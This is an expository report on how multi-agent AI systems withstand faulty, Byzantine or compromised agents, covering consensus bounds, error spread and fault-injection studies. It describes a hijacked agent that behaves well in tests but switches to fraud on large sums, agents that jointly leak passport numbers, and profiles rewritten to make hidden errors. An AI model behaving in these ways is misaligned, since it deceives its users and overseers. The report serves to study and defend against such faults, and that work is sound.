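# Robustness of multi-agent AI systems to unpredictable agents and users

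## What it means for a group of agents to be robust

In engineering, robustness is a system's ability to keep doing its job when conditions depart from what its designers expected. For a group of AI agents, those conditions include the behavior of its own members and users. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts toward a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, with software that turns the model's text into actions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the process as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with the available tools, observes the result and repeats.

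Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows, for example by sending it a message or editing a shared calendar. The agents may run on the same underlying model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by the interaction between participants, regardless of the number of models. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, had not yet seen one deliberately connect different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Planned coordination between agents was rare in general, though coding tools already start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel.

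In a hypothetical travel service, a user asks the front-desk agent for a weekend in Lisbon for no more than €700, arriving in time for a wedding on Saturday morning. The front-desk agent passes the flight search to a flight agent and the room search to a hotel agent, then asks a payment agent to charge the user's card. The front-desk agent is an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and combines or checks the results. The communication structure is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. Here it is a star, with the front-desk agent in the middle. If the flight and hotel agents could also write to each other, they could settle arrival times without the orchestrator, but a mistake by either could then reach the other directly as well as through the orchestrator.

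### Unpredictable participants

The hotel agent may stop answering. The usual remedy is a time-out, in which the front-desk agent waits a set period and then tries another hotel agent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease pointed out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a time-out can reveal a missing message only if there is a known limit on how long a working participant takes to produce and deliver one. A language-model agent may need ten seconds for one hotel search and ten minutes for the next, so a short time-out discards agents that are still working and a long one keeps the user waiting.

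A majority vote among several agents can correct errors that time-outs miss, such as when a hotel agent answers promptly but gets the check-in date wrong in one reply out of twenty. If three such agents err independently, at least two of them will be wrong on the same request less than 1% of the time, so the vote removes most of the mistakes. It doesn't help when all three misread the same ambiguous date format.

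A vote is also weaker protection against an agent that misleads on purpose. An attacker who has taken over the hotel agent can make it return good rooms in every test, switch to a fraudulent listing when the sum is large, and give the front-desk agent and the payment agent different prices. A Byzantine agent is one that the designers assume could behave in any way, including this. The name comes from Lamport and colleagues' 1982 paper, in which generals besieging a city must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. An honest agent follows the agreed procedure. Loyal generals in the 1982 paper carry it out correctly by definition, but an honest language-model agent can follow its instructions and still misread a date. The classical guarantees for fully connected groups also require at least 3B + 1 members to tolerate B Byzantine ones, a condition that *Resilient Consensus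 in Agentic AI* (2026) applies to language-model agents.

Some agents cause trouble while working exactly as their owners intend. A hotel agent run by a booking platform, for example, may recommend the rooms that earn the platform the highest commission. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, distinguished self-interested participants from Byzantine ones, because a defence against either can fail against the other. Byzantine defences need a limit on how many members deviate, and no limit is believable when every member gains by breaking the rules. A design that relies only on self-interest can fail too, because a single broken machine may behave in ways that no incentive explains. Their system, which let people back up files on one another's computers, allowed fewer than a third of the members to be Byzantine and any number of the rest to be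 self-interested. It made deviation unprofitable for the self-interested members, for instance by letting others refuse service to anyone who withheld an expected message.

Users can be unpredictable too. One asks for "somewhere central" without saying central to what, another moves the return flight to Monday after the payment has gone through, and a third is actually the account holder's brother. The agents can't establish what a user meant by voting, and all four may agree on the wrong trip. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), the field's standard vocabulary since 2004, recognizes that a service can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification never described what was needed. The remedy for a vague request is to ask the user what they meant. The brother's request calls for an identity check.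 Avižienis and colleagues hold that an outside fault does harm only where the system already has a weakness that lets it in, and here the weakness is a payment agent that accepts any instruction from the chat window.

Protecting a group against every kind of failure by its members takes a lot of communication. To pass a single order among seven generals, two of them traitors, Lamport and colleagues' basic method needs 120 messages in its last round alone. They concluded that the only way to reduce this overhead is to assume something about the type of failure. A designer therefore has to make such an assumption, which may be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues treat the mismatch between the faults a designer assumed and those that occur as one of the main limits on any fault-tolerant system. For example, even excellent time-outs give a travel service no protection against an agent that replies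 on time with false information.

### Robust to what, and by how much

It follows that "robust" is an incomplete description until someone has filled in the blanks. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) asks researchers to state the system, the property that counts as its performance, the set of disturbances, and the way they will measure how little the performance changes. For the travel service, let P₀ be the share of requests that end in an acceptable trip when nothing goes wrong, and P(d) the share under a disturbance d. The service is robust to a set of disturbances D, with tolerated loss L, if

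P₀ − P(d) ≤ L for every d in D.

The left-hand side is the performance drop. Suppose the service succeeds on 92% of requests when undisturbed, 85% when the hotel agent stops responding for ten minutes, and 61% when a fifth of that agent's replies contain wrong dates. If the tolerated loss is 10 percentage points, the service is robust to the silence, which lowers its success rate by 7 points, but not to the wrong dates, which lower it by 31.

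Each blank can be filled in different ways. The inequality above uses the worst disturbance in the set, while averaging over the set gives a more favorable but often less useful figure. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021), which concerns agents that learn by trial and reward, sets the tolerated loss as a fraction of the original performance and admits only disturbances that keep the environment within a stated distance of the original. Which disturbances the set contains matters at least as much. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores a single agent separately on broken tools, on harmless changes to its environment such as a new date format, and on rewordings of the same request, because an agent that copes with a failed tool may still fail when a user phrases a cancellation differently.

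The measure of performance also needs care, because a group can fail on either validity or liveness. Validity means that the result is acceptable. If the agents book and pay for the weekend after the wedding, the result is invalid. Liveness means that the group reaches a result at all. Suppose the flight agent proposes Friday to Sunday, the hotel agent replies that Thursday to Saturday is cheaper, and the flight agent searches again and proposes new times. If they continue like this until the fares expire, they fail to book a trip even though every message was sensible.

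The distinction is an old one in the theory of concurrent programs, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined it precisely in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property, such as validity, rules out some bad event, and a run in which that event occurs has violated the property whatever happens afterwards. A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually, which remains possible however long the run has lasted. They proved that every property of a program's runs is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property. No finite observation can show that liveness has failed, because the agents might still settle later, so testers set a deadline. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language-model agents try to settle on a number within 50 rounds and sorted the runs into valid agreement, invalid agreement and no agreement. Most of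 the failures were cases of no agreement, which a test that examined only the groups' answers would have missed.

A designer can also intervene at several points. Preventing a fault means stopping it from arising, for example by giving the hotel agent dates in a fixed format so that it cannot misread them. Tolerating a fault means that it arises but the user never notices, as when a second hotel agent takes over from one that does not respond. Recovery begins after something has gone wrong for the user, as when the front-desk agent cancels the wrong room within the refund period and books the right one. This report follows Reid and colleagues in using "recovery" to mean detecting and containing a failure that is already under way. Avižienis and colleagues instead use the word for a step within fault tolerance, in which the system repairs its internal state before the user is affected. *Beyond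 Robustness* (2021), which is about teams of robots, makes a related distinction. It measures robustness by the performance lost during a disruption and reserves "resilience" for systems that reorganise themselves in response.

Tolerating a fault can also hide it. If the first hotel agent stops responding and the second covers for it without anyone noticing, the service has no spare left and will stop if the second agent also goes silent. Avižienis and colleagues therefore advise combining such masking with error detection.

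### Sound agents, failed trip

Now suppose that every agent in the travel service works properly and the user is clear. The flight agent finds the cheapest flight that arrives before Saturday morning, which costs €390 and lands at 23:40 on Friday. The hotel agent finds a well-reviewed guesthouse near the church for €340, but its reception closes at 22:00. The front-desk agent relays everything accurately. The payment agent has orders to refuse any single charge above €700, so it approves both, even though they total €730. The user arrives after reception has closed and cannot get in.

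Each agent would pass a test of its own task every time. The trip failed because no agent had the job of comparing the landing time with the closing time, or the total with the limit. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write more generally in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden outcome alone may reach it together when the outcome requires two capabilities at once. For example, the hotel agent might be able to read stored passport numbers but not send anything outside the service, while the flight agent can write to outside addresses but not read stored data. Neither can leak a passport number alone, but they can if they are connected. The counterexample is deliberately small and doesn't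 show how often such combinations occur in practice. It does show that checking each agent separately cannot guarantee that the combined system is safe.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested working systems on tasks similar to the travel service's. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 users had to arrange a shared food order, restaurant reservation or trip booking. In each scenario one user made a specific request, such as paying more than an even share so that the others would pay less. Either a single coordinating agent served everybody, or each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The single coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

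Much of the gap seems to come from timing. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in a booking, the request had been sent to the agent that finalised the booking, but that agent had the message in front of it when it did so in only 47–67% of them. When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its pending messages, teams running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when rerun without the rule. This is good evidence that the arrangement was at fault, because the rule changed the checkout procedure but not the model. Some agents were also at fault. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the user's request, and the researchers could not establish how much of the gap those edits explain.

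Separate agents do not always do worse than a coordinator. In another of the experiment's settings, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, using the same models throughout. Opus 5 teams at first handled 70.5% of cases successfully, against 84.3% for the coordinator. The researchers then told every team agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information that arrived through other callers and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the teams handled 95.3% of cases successfully, more than the coordinator did without them.

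*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly advises organisations to test for behaviour that emerges between agents even after each agent has passed its own evaluation. A failure in a group test may still have nothing to do with the group, so Yang and colleagues propose removing the connection between the agents and running the task again. If the passport number still leaks, a single agent is responsible, and otherwise the combination caused the leak. This comparison cannot be used for failures that require a group, such as a rigged vote among agents.

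## How one agent's error spreads, and what stops it

The simplest estimate of how mistakes add up in a group treats any one of them as fatal. Suppose n agents each err with probability p, and a single surviving error spoils the result. All n agents get their part right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the group fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A checker that finds and corrects a share d of the errors lowers each agent's effective error rate to p(1 − d). The group then fails with probability

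1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If five agents each err independently one time in ten, and any uncorrected error makes the group fail, the group fails about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If a checker corrects three quarters of the errors, the failure rate falls to about 12% (1 − 0.975⁵).

Both formulas assume that the agents err independently and that the checker is equally likely to catch any agent's error. If the five agents always erred on the same requests, the group would fail on 10% of them instead of 41%. The second formula also assumes that the checker never damages correct work.

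One agent's error often causes another. Suppose the travel service's flight agent reports the 23:40 landing as 11:40. The hotel agent relies on that time and, without making any mistake of its own, books the guesthouse whose reception closes at 22:00. A more careful hotel agent might look up the flight number, notice the discrepancy and ask which time is right. Whether errors multiply or die out depends on how often agents adopt them and how often they correct them.

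### Adoption against correction

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes this contest with a model that resembles those used for infections. Let s(t) list how likely each agent is to hold the error at step t. An agent picks up the error from a neighbour at rate β and drops it at rate δ, and a matrix A records who sends messages to whom. While the error is still rare,

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t),

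where I is the identity matrix. The error grows at this early stage if βρ(A) > δ. Here ρ(A) is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the links feed messages back through the group. It equals 4 for five agents that all message one another, and 2 for five agents in a star. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, an error spreads in the first group (0.4 is more than 0.3) and dies out in the second (0.2 is less).

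In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because messages never return to an earlier agent. An error can't grow by circulating, but it can still reach the final answer in one pass down the chain. The condition therefore covers only whether errors grow, and the final answer can still be wrong. The model's curves stayed close to the measured spread of errors in stars, chains and meshes. However, the researchers had fitted the parameters to each structure, so the match is better evidence that the model can describe how errors spread than that it can predict their spread in a new system.

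Errors can also decrease as text passes from one agent to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) ran 500 chains of agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, each agent refining the text it received, and scored the unsupported or false claims at every stage. In three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, though each handover also slightly reduced factual consistency and quality. These agents had the job of improving a text, which gave them a reason to correct errors. An agent told to book a room for a given date has less reason to question the date.

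*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the point where each went wrong. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the first error. Typically, an agent formed a mistaken belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In one collection of logs, invented facts took a median of 5 steps to surface and misread observations took 8.5, perhaps because a misreading starts from something real and looks more plausible.

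Part of that collection came from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents. In 90% of its failed runs, the agents had evidence that contradicted the error but did not use it. Some component detected a problem in 41% of the runs, often because the orchestrator's progress ledger flagged a loop, but this did not lead to an effective response. Such detections do not increase d in the formula above.

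### Linear, flat and hierarchical groups

If agents adopt or correct errors depending on who talks to whom, some communication structures should limit the spread of errors better than others. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by making one agent at a time faulty in six existing systems, without warning the other agents.

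Two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject, introduce the errors. In AutoTransform, a language model reads the agent's profile, the text that defines its role, and lists ways such an agent could err without the others noticing. It then rewrites the profile so that the agent does its usual job but makes these hidden errors. AutoInject, a form of fault injection, changes the agent's messages but not the agent itself. A language model replaces a chosen share of the lines or sentences in each message, by default a fifth, with wrong ones.

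AutoInject gives exact control over the amount of error, whereas AutoTransform depends on how well the agent follows its instructions to make errors. Agents running on GPT-3.5 sometimes stopped following those instructions, and AutoTransform lowered the groups' performance by 11.4 points on average. With GPT-4o, which follows instructions better, the drop was 18.2 points. AutoInject caused similar drops with both models (12.1 points with GPT-3.5 and 11.3 with GPT-4o).

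The six systems used three structures. In a linear group, messages pass one way from agent to agent. In a flat group, all the agents exchange messages with one another. In a hierarchical group, one agent is above the others, which may also talk among themselves.

| Structure | System | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final result | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer | All four |
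| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester | Code only |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | "User" (also an agent) | All four |
| Flat | SPP | 2–5 | Programmer | AI assistant | Code only |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge | All four |
| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic | All four |

The tasks were 164 Python programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons in which the agents had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. All scores ran from 0 to 100. Hierarchical groups lost 5.5 points on average, flat groups 10.5 and linear groups 23.7. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' smaller loss to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of the same work and can choose the sound one.

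The differences between tasks were about as large. Groups lost 22.6 points on programming, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on comparing answers and 4.7 on translation. One wrong line can make a program fail its tests, while a translation with one clumsy phrase still gets most of the marks. Groups with no faulty members beat a single agent by only about five points on average, so one faulty member could cancel the benefit of using a group.

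Most systems also coped better with syntactic errors, such as code that does not run, than with semantic ones, such as a loop that starts at 1 when it should start at 0. Semantic errors look like ordinary code, and finding them requires understanding the task. False comments in the code misled all six systems. In one example, the agents spotted a bug when the code had no comments, but accepted the same code when the faulty agent added a comment claiming to have corrected the bug.

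Faulty agents did more damage when they gave instructions than when they carried them out. On the programming problems, Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty "user", the agent that instructs the assistant. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. An assistant whose role is to follow instructions has little basis for rejecting a bad one. The gaps of four to five points come from only two systems and one task, but they suggest that designers should check agents' instructions as carefully as the resulting work.

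Sometimes the injected errors helped. With GPT-3.5, MAD, a debate between two agents before a judge, gained up to 12.1% at comparing answers. With GPT-4o, the largest gain was 4.2%, on programming. Huang and colleagues describe two ways errors can help. In one Camel run, a function for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake when AutoInject added a more obvious one. The other agent asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. In MAD, two debaters running on the same model can start repeating themselves, and a strange message can break the loop. Raising the share of wrong lines per message from 40% to 60% also improved the scores of three systems, apparently because the other agents noticed errors they had missed at the lower rate.

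The ranking of structures is less well supported than it looks from the three averages. The experiment tested only two systems per structure, and the systems also differ in their prompts, roles, number of agents and tools. Self-collaboration, for instance, runs its code through an external compiler. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so the other three tasks test just one linear system and one flat one. The faulty coder in a linear system is also the only agent writing the code, whereas the faulty debater in MAD works alongside a sound agent answering the same question. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effect of having a second opinion.

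The paper's figures are also not entirely consistent. Its conclusion puts the drops for the hierarchical structure at 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of damage, which cannot average to 5.5%. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both several generations old by late 2026, don't show how current models would respond to another agent's error.

### Letting agents object

Huang and colleagues also tried two fixes on the weaker structures. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's profile that lets the agent question the messages it receives. Many agents can spot another agent's error, since they usually run on the same model, but their role descriptions confine them to their own task. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors before passing it on.

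In the Self-collaboration system, the group solved 76.2% of the programming problems when nothing was wrong and 43.3% when AutoTransform had corrupted the coder. The Challenger raised this to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4% and the two together to 75.0%. The share of the loss that they recovered together is

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 ≈ 96.4%.

On a test of 164 problems, the group therefore recovered about 52 of the 54 it had lost. The abstract's figure of "up to 96.4%" applies only to this system with this kind of damage. Against AutoInject, the same calculation gives about 93%.

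The Inspector did nearly all of this alone when the coder was corrupted, and adding the Challenger solved only one more problem. Against AutoInject, the Challenger did better than the Inspector (72.0% to 67.7%). The repairs changed accuracy little when the group had no faults. The Challenger alone lowered the score from 76.2% to 74.6%, and using both raised it to 76.8%. The repairs do add work, since an Inspector has to read every message. The experiment never introduced faults into the Inspector, although a fault there would be unusually harmful because the Inspector can rewrite all the group's messages.

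Letting agents talk for longer did not help. In Camel, the conversations that ended in correct code averaged 8.9 rounds after error injection, compared with 11.6 for those that ended in wrong code.

### What a 17-fold amplification means

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled more of the differences that blur the comparison of structures. They gave every arrangement the same tools, the same task prompts and a matched budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. One agent working alone served as the baseline for four kinds of group:

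- independent agents, which work separately until a final step combines their outputs;
- centralised agents, which report to an orchestrator;
- decentralised agents, which debate with one another;
- hybrid groups, which have an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents.

The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. A later revision extended this to 260 combinations on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, planning in Minecraft and software repair. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

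According to the abstract, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised coordination holds the factor to 4.4. The first version defined error amplification as the group's probability of failure divided by a single agent's, but that ratio cannot reach 17.2. If a single agent fails with probability q, and any one error among n independent agents spoils the result, the ratio is

(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q.

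The chance that at least one of n agents errs is at most nq, the sum of their separate chances, so the ratio is at most n. For the independent groups, which had three agents, that limit is 3. The single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, which sets a tighter limit of 1.9, the ratio for a group that always failed. Based on average success rates, the actual ratio was about 1.2 for independent agents, which failed 63.0% of the time, and almost exactly 1 for centralised ones, which failed 53.7% of the time.

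The revision labels 17.2 and 4.4 as "trace-level" amplification, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the run records, and it measures task outcomes separately. Each arrangement has one constant trace-level figure, applied to all six benchmarks. These figures can't mean that the groups make that many times as many mistakes, because the same paper reports that groups with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The amplification factor had no significant effect of its own on success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination. Independent agents also exchange no messages, so the factor can't be measuring how one agent's error spreads to another.

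The study's breakdown of errors is more informative. Single agents left out something they had established earlier at a rate of 15.8–25.2%, depending on the setting, compared with 8.3% for centralised groups. Single agents contradicted themselves at a rate of 12.3–18.7%, and centralised groups at a rate of 9.1%. Independent groups showed no such improvement over single agents. Coordination introduced other errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised groups and 12.4% in hybrid ones. An orchestrator's checking also took time. Centralised groups averaged 27.7 turns of reasoning, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

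Whether a group did better than a single agent depended mainly on the task. Centralised groups did 80.8% better at financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. All the groups did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at Minecraft planning, because each step changes the materials available for the next.

Kim and colleagues later tried three newer models on the web research benchmark. Centralised groups beat a single agent with all three. Independent groups did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%) but slightly better with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% against 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% against 34%). An orchestrator that reviews the work therefore seems to help more reliably than separate agents working without review.

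### Searching for a structure that survives failures

People designed all the structures above, but in *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a program to propose new ones. They used groups of 10 to 20 agents. The agents first answer a question separately. Over two more rounds, they read the answers of the agents linked to them and revise their own, and then they take a majority vote. In each round, every agent gives a random answer with probability p.

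If F(p) is the group's accuracy at failure rate p, its resilience is

R = (1 / F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

the average accuracy across all failure rates as a fraction of the undisturbed accuracy. The researchers estimated it from six values of p. For example, a group that scores 80% undisturbed, and 78%, 72%, 60%, 40% and 10% as p rises in steps of 0.2, has a resilience of about 0.74. Because the measure is relative, a mediocre group can score well on it. One of the paper's example groups has a resilience of 0.81 and an accuracy of only 41%.

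Testing a single group of ten agents this way could take hours, which is too slow to search thousands of structures. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to predict, from a group's links and the question, whether the group would answer correctly at each failure rate. Its predictions were right 86% of the time. A language model then learned to propose structures by reinforcement learning. Its reward rose with a structure's predicted resilience and fell if the structure had more links than permitted.

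In a second stage, the researchers rewrote each agent's prompt. They collected cases in which an agent's neighbours had corrected or misled it, and had a stronger model use both kinds to write new instructions. A resulting prompt has the agent look for valid points in the others' answers while staying wary of misleading ones. This is close to the Challenger, except that the instructions reflect what went wrong in that agent's position.

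With agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, ResMAS had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, group size and number of links. Its margin over the best competing method ranged from 0.002 to 0.091. With ten agents and twenty links, it scored 0.822 on a chess task, where the nearest competitor scored 0.731. With twenty agents and sixty links, it scored 0.853 on mathematics problems, and the nearest competitor scored 0.846. Removing either of its two stages lowered resilience on every task.

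The prompts may have mattered more than the links between agents. Methods that tuned the prompts but linked the agents at random scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on mathematics. G-Designer, which optimised the links for accuracy but kept a plain prompt, scored between 0.48 and 0.57.

In the paper's illustrated example, ResMAS gave every agent the same number of links, while G-Designer connected several agents to one hub and left others isolated. An even network has no hub whose failure affects everyone. The faults here differ from those behind the advice to build hierarchies, so the two findings need not conflict. Random wrong answers tend to scatter over many options, so a majority vote can still be correct despite many of them. Huang and colleagues' faulty agents gave plausible errors, which a judge could catch by comparing versions. An even network would not necessarily withstand agents that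 push the same false answer. Guarantees against that kind of fault require stricter properties from consensus theory, such as r-robustness.

### A second route for the evidence

Tests on newer models produced a different ranking of structures. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. When a fault occurred, flat groups still succeeded 53.0% of the time, sequential groups 3.3% and hierarchical groups 3.2%.

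In the sequential workflow, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed it to an agent that made the decision. The flat workflow added a link that carried a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. The hierarchical workflow had a supervisor and only one worker, so the supervisor, unlike the judge in MAD, had no second version to compare. In both experiments, the best structure was the one that gave the deciding agent another source for the information the fault had damaged.

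The size of the gap reflects where the researchers placed the faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the handover of evidence, where the flat workflow has its spare link. When a message went missing at that point, the flat groups' success rate was more than 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When the fault hit an earlier message, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points. The success criterion was also demanding, since some runs with a correct final answer counted as failures because the expected evidence was missing.

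Agents could sometimes recover lost information by looking it up again. In the website administration tasks, the worker read tables from a site in a loop. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs in which one of these readings never arrived, the agents obtained a later table in 82 and succeeded in 74 of those. The other 28 runs all failed. None of the 110 matching runs succeeded when the fault came after the loop had ended.

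Using a better model did little to make up for the missing information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues matched 1,408 faulted cases across all the models and structures. Switching to the flat structure fixed 19.3–27.0% of the failures, while switching to another of the three models fixed 0.2–4.5%. The spare route doesn't help when the same fault reaches every copy of the evidence.

Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. When a handover of evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, every fully recorded failure produced an immediate sign of trouble. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures were silent, and the agents continued without reacting to the gap. In one run, the verifier accepted a well-formed message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. A checker therefore needs a list of what a message must contain.

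More links between agents also preserve details that get lost in retelling. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) planted traceable pieces of information in groups of agents running on GPT-4.1 mini. Between 96% and 100% of them survived when agents could message whoever needed them directly, compared with 78% in a branching tree and 50% in a structure where several paths merged. But direct links preserve false statements just as well, and in the spread model above, the fully connected group was the one in which errors grew. An extra link helps most when it lets the receiver check a message against its original source.

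Designers can rarely add links and checks everywhere, so they need to know which agent to protect. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, estimate this by running the same task twice, once normally and once with an error added. They measure how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. If three agents in a row pass on 80%, 50% and 50% of the difference they receive, then 20% of the original difference (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) reaches the end. Their method, REPA, does this calculation with matrices, because one kind of error can turn into another, and adds up the contributions of all the paths through the group.

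REPA predicted how conditions would rank by how strongly an added error changed the final output. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.47 for a regression that tried to predict the result directly. The test covered six workflows and three Qwen models. The predictions are about sensitivity to errors rather than the rate of failure, because a large change in the output does not always make the answer wrong.

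The researchers then looked for the agent whose work had deteriorated most after accounting for the errors it received, and gave that agent documents retrieved for the original question. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, with 16% more tokens used. The comparison groups had no retrieved documents, so the gain reflects both the documents themselves and the choice of which agent received them.

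## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

Checking a message against its source helps only if the source sends everyone the same message. Suppose an attacker has taken over the travel service's front-desk agent, which now tells the flight agent to book for Friday and the hotel agent to book for Saturday. If the two booking agents compare orders, they will see that the dates conflict, but neither can tell whether the front-desk agent sent conflicting orders or the other booking agent is misreporting its own.

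Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out how many honest members a group needs to overcome this. They were studying fault-tolerant computers, whose processors had to agree on the time or on a sensor reading even if a broken processor reported different values to different neighbors. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one. In 1982, Lamport and colleagues recast the problem as a story about generals, which Lamport hoped would draw more attention to it.

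### Three agents and one traitor

In the 1982 version, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All honest lieutenants must act on the same order, and if the commander is honest, that order must be the one the commander sent. In this example, the front-desk agent is the commander, the flight and hotel agents are lieutenants who can tell each other what they heard, and one of the three agents is Byzantine.

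First suppose the hotel agent is faulty. The front-desk agent, the commander, tells both lieutenants to book for Friday, but the hotel agent falsely tells the flight agent that its order was for Saturday. Since the commander is honest, the flight agent must book for Friday.

Now suppose the front-desk agent is the faulty one, and it tells the flight agent "Friday" and the hotel agent "Saturday". The hotel agent truthfully reports that its order was for Saturday. The flight agent has received the same two messages as before, so it again books for Friday. By the same reasoning, the hotel agent must follow a direct order for Saturday whatever the flight agent reports. The two honest agents therefore book different days. Pease and colleagues proved that three agents cannot solve the problem, however many rounds of messages they exchange.

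Adding a fourth agent, the payment agent, as a third lieutenant is enough to solve the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it holds, or an agreed default if there is no majority. If the commander is honest and one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant has two true versions and one false one, so it follows the true order. If the commander is Byzantine, the three lieutenants are all honest and pass on what they heard, so they hold the same three versions and make the same choice, though the order they follow may still be a bad one.

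In general, N agents can tolerate B Byzantine ones only if

N ≥ 3B + 1.

Lamport and colleagues derived this from the three-agent case. Suppose a procedure allowed six agents to tolerate two Byzantine ones. Three agents could then run it by each playing two of the six roles. A single Byzantine agent among the three would control only two roles, which the procedure tolerates, so the three would reach agreement. But three agents cannot guarantee agreement when one is Byzantine, so no such procedure exists. The same argument shows that no group of 3B or fewer agents can tolerate B Byzantine ones. It takes four agents to tolerate one Byzantine agent, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. A group of seven with three Byzantine agents therefore cannot guarantee agreement, even though most of its agents are honest.

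### What the bound assumes

The procedure for four agents relies on three assumptions about messages: they arrive intact, the receiver knows who sent them, and the receiver can tell when one is missing. Detecting a missing message requires a limit on response times, as any time-out does, and clocks that roughly agree. If an honest agent starts preparing a message by time T, needs at most μ to produce and deliver it, and has a clock within τ of the receiver's, the receiver can stop waiting at T + μ + τ. Lamport and colleagues report that without synchronized clocks or something equivalent, no procedure works, even if a Byzantine agent can only stay silent.

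These waits add up, because tolerating B Byzantine agents can take B + 1 rounds of messages. If a language-model agent may need ten minutes to reply, a group that tolerates two Byzantine agents may have to wait half an hour for the messages alone before it reaches a decision.

The bound also assumes that a Byzantine agent can misreport what others told it. Digital signatures prevent this. If the front-desk agent had to sign its orders and sent conflicting ones to the flight and hotel agents, they could compare the signed orders and conclude that the front-desk agent was at fault. With signatures that nobody can forge, honest agents can agree on an order no matter how many other agents are Byzantine, although a majority vote on what to do still needs an honest majority. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it, but not that the content is true. For example, an honest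 agent that has misread a date will sign a message with the wrong date.

Another possible remedy is a shared channel on which everyone sees the same message. Lamport and colleagues warn that this can fail even in hardware, because a faulty device may put a borderline signal on a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Language models can likewise interpret the same ambiguous text differently. One honest agent may read "03/04" as 3 April and another as 4 March.

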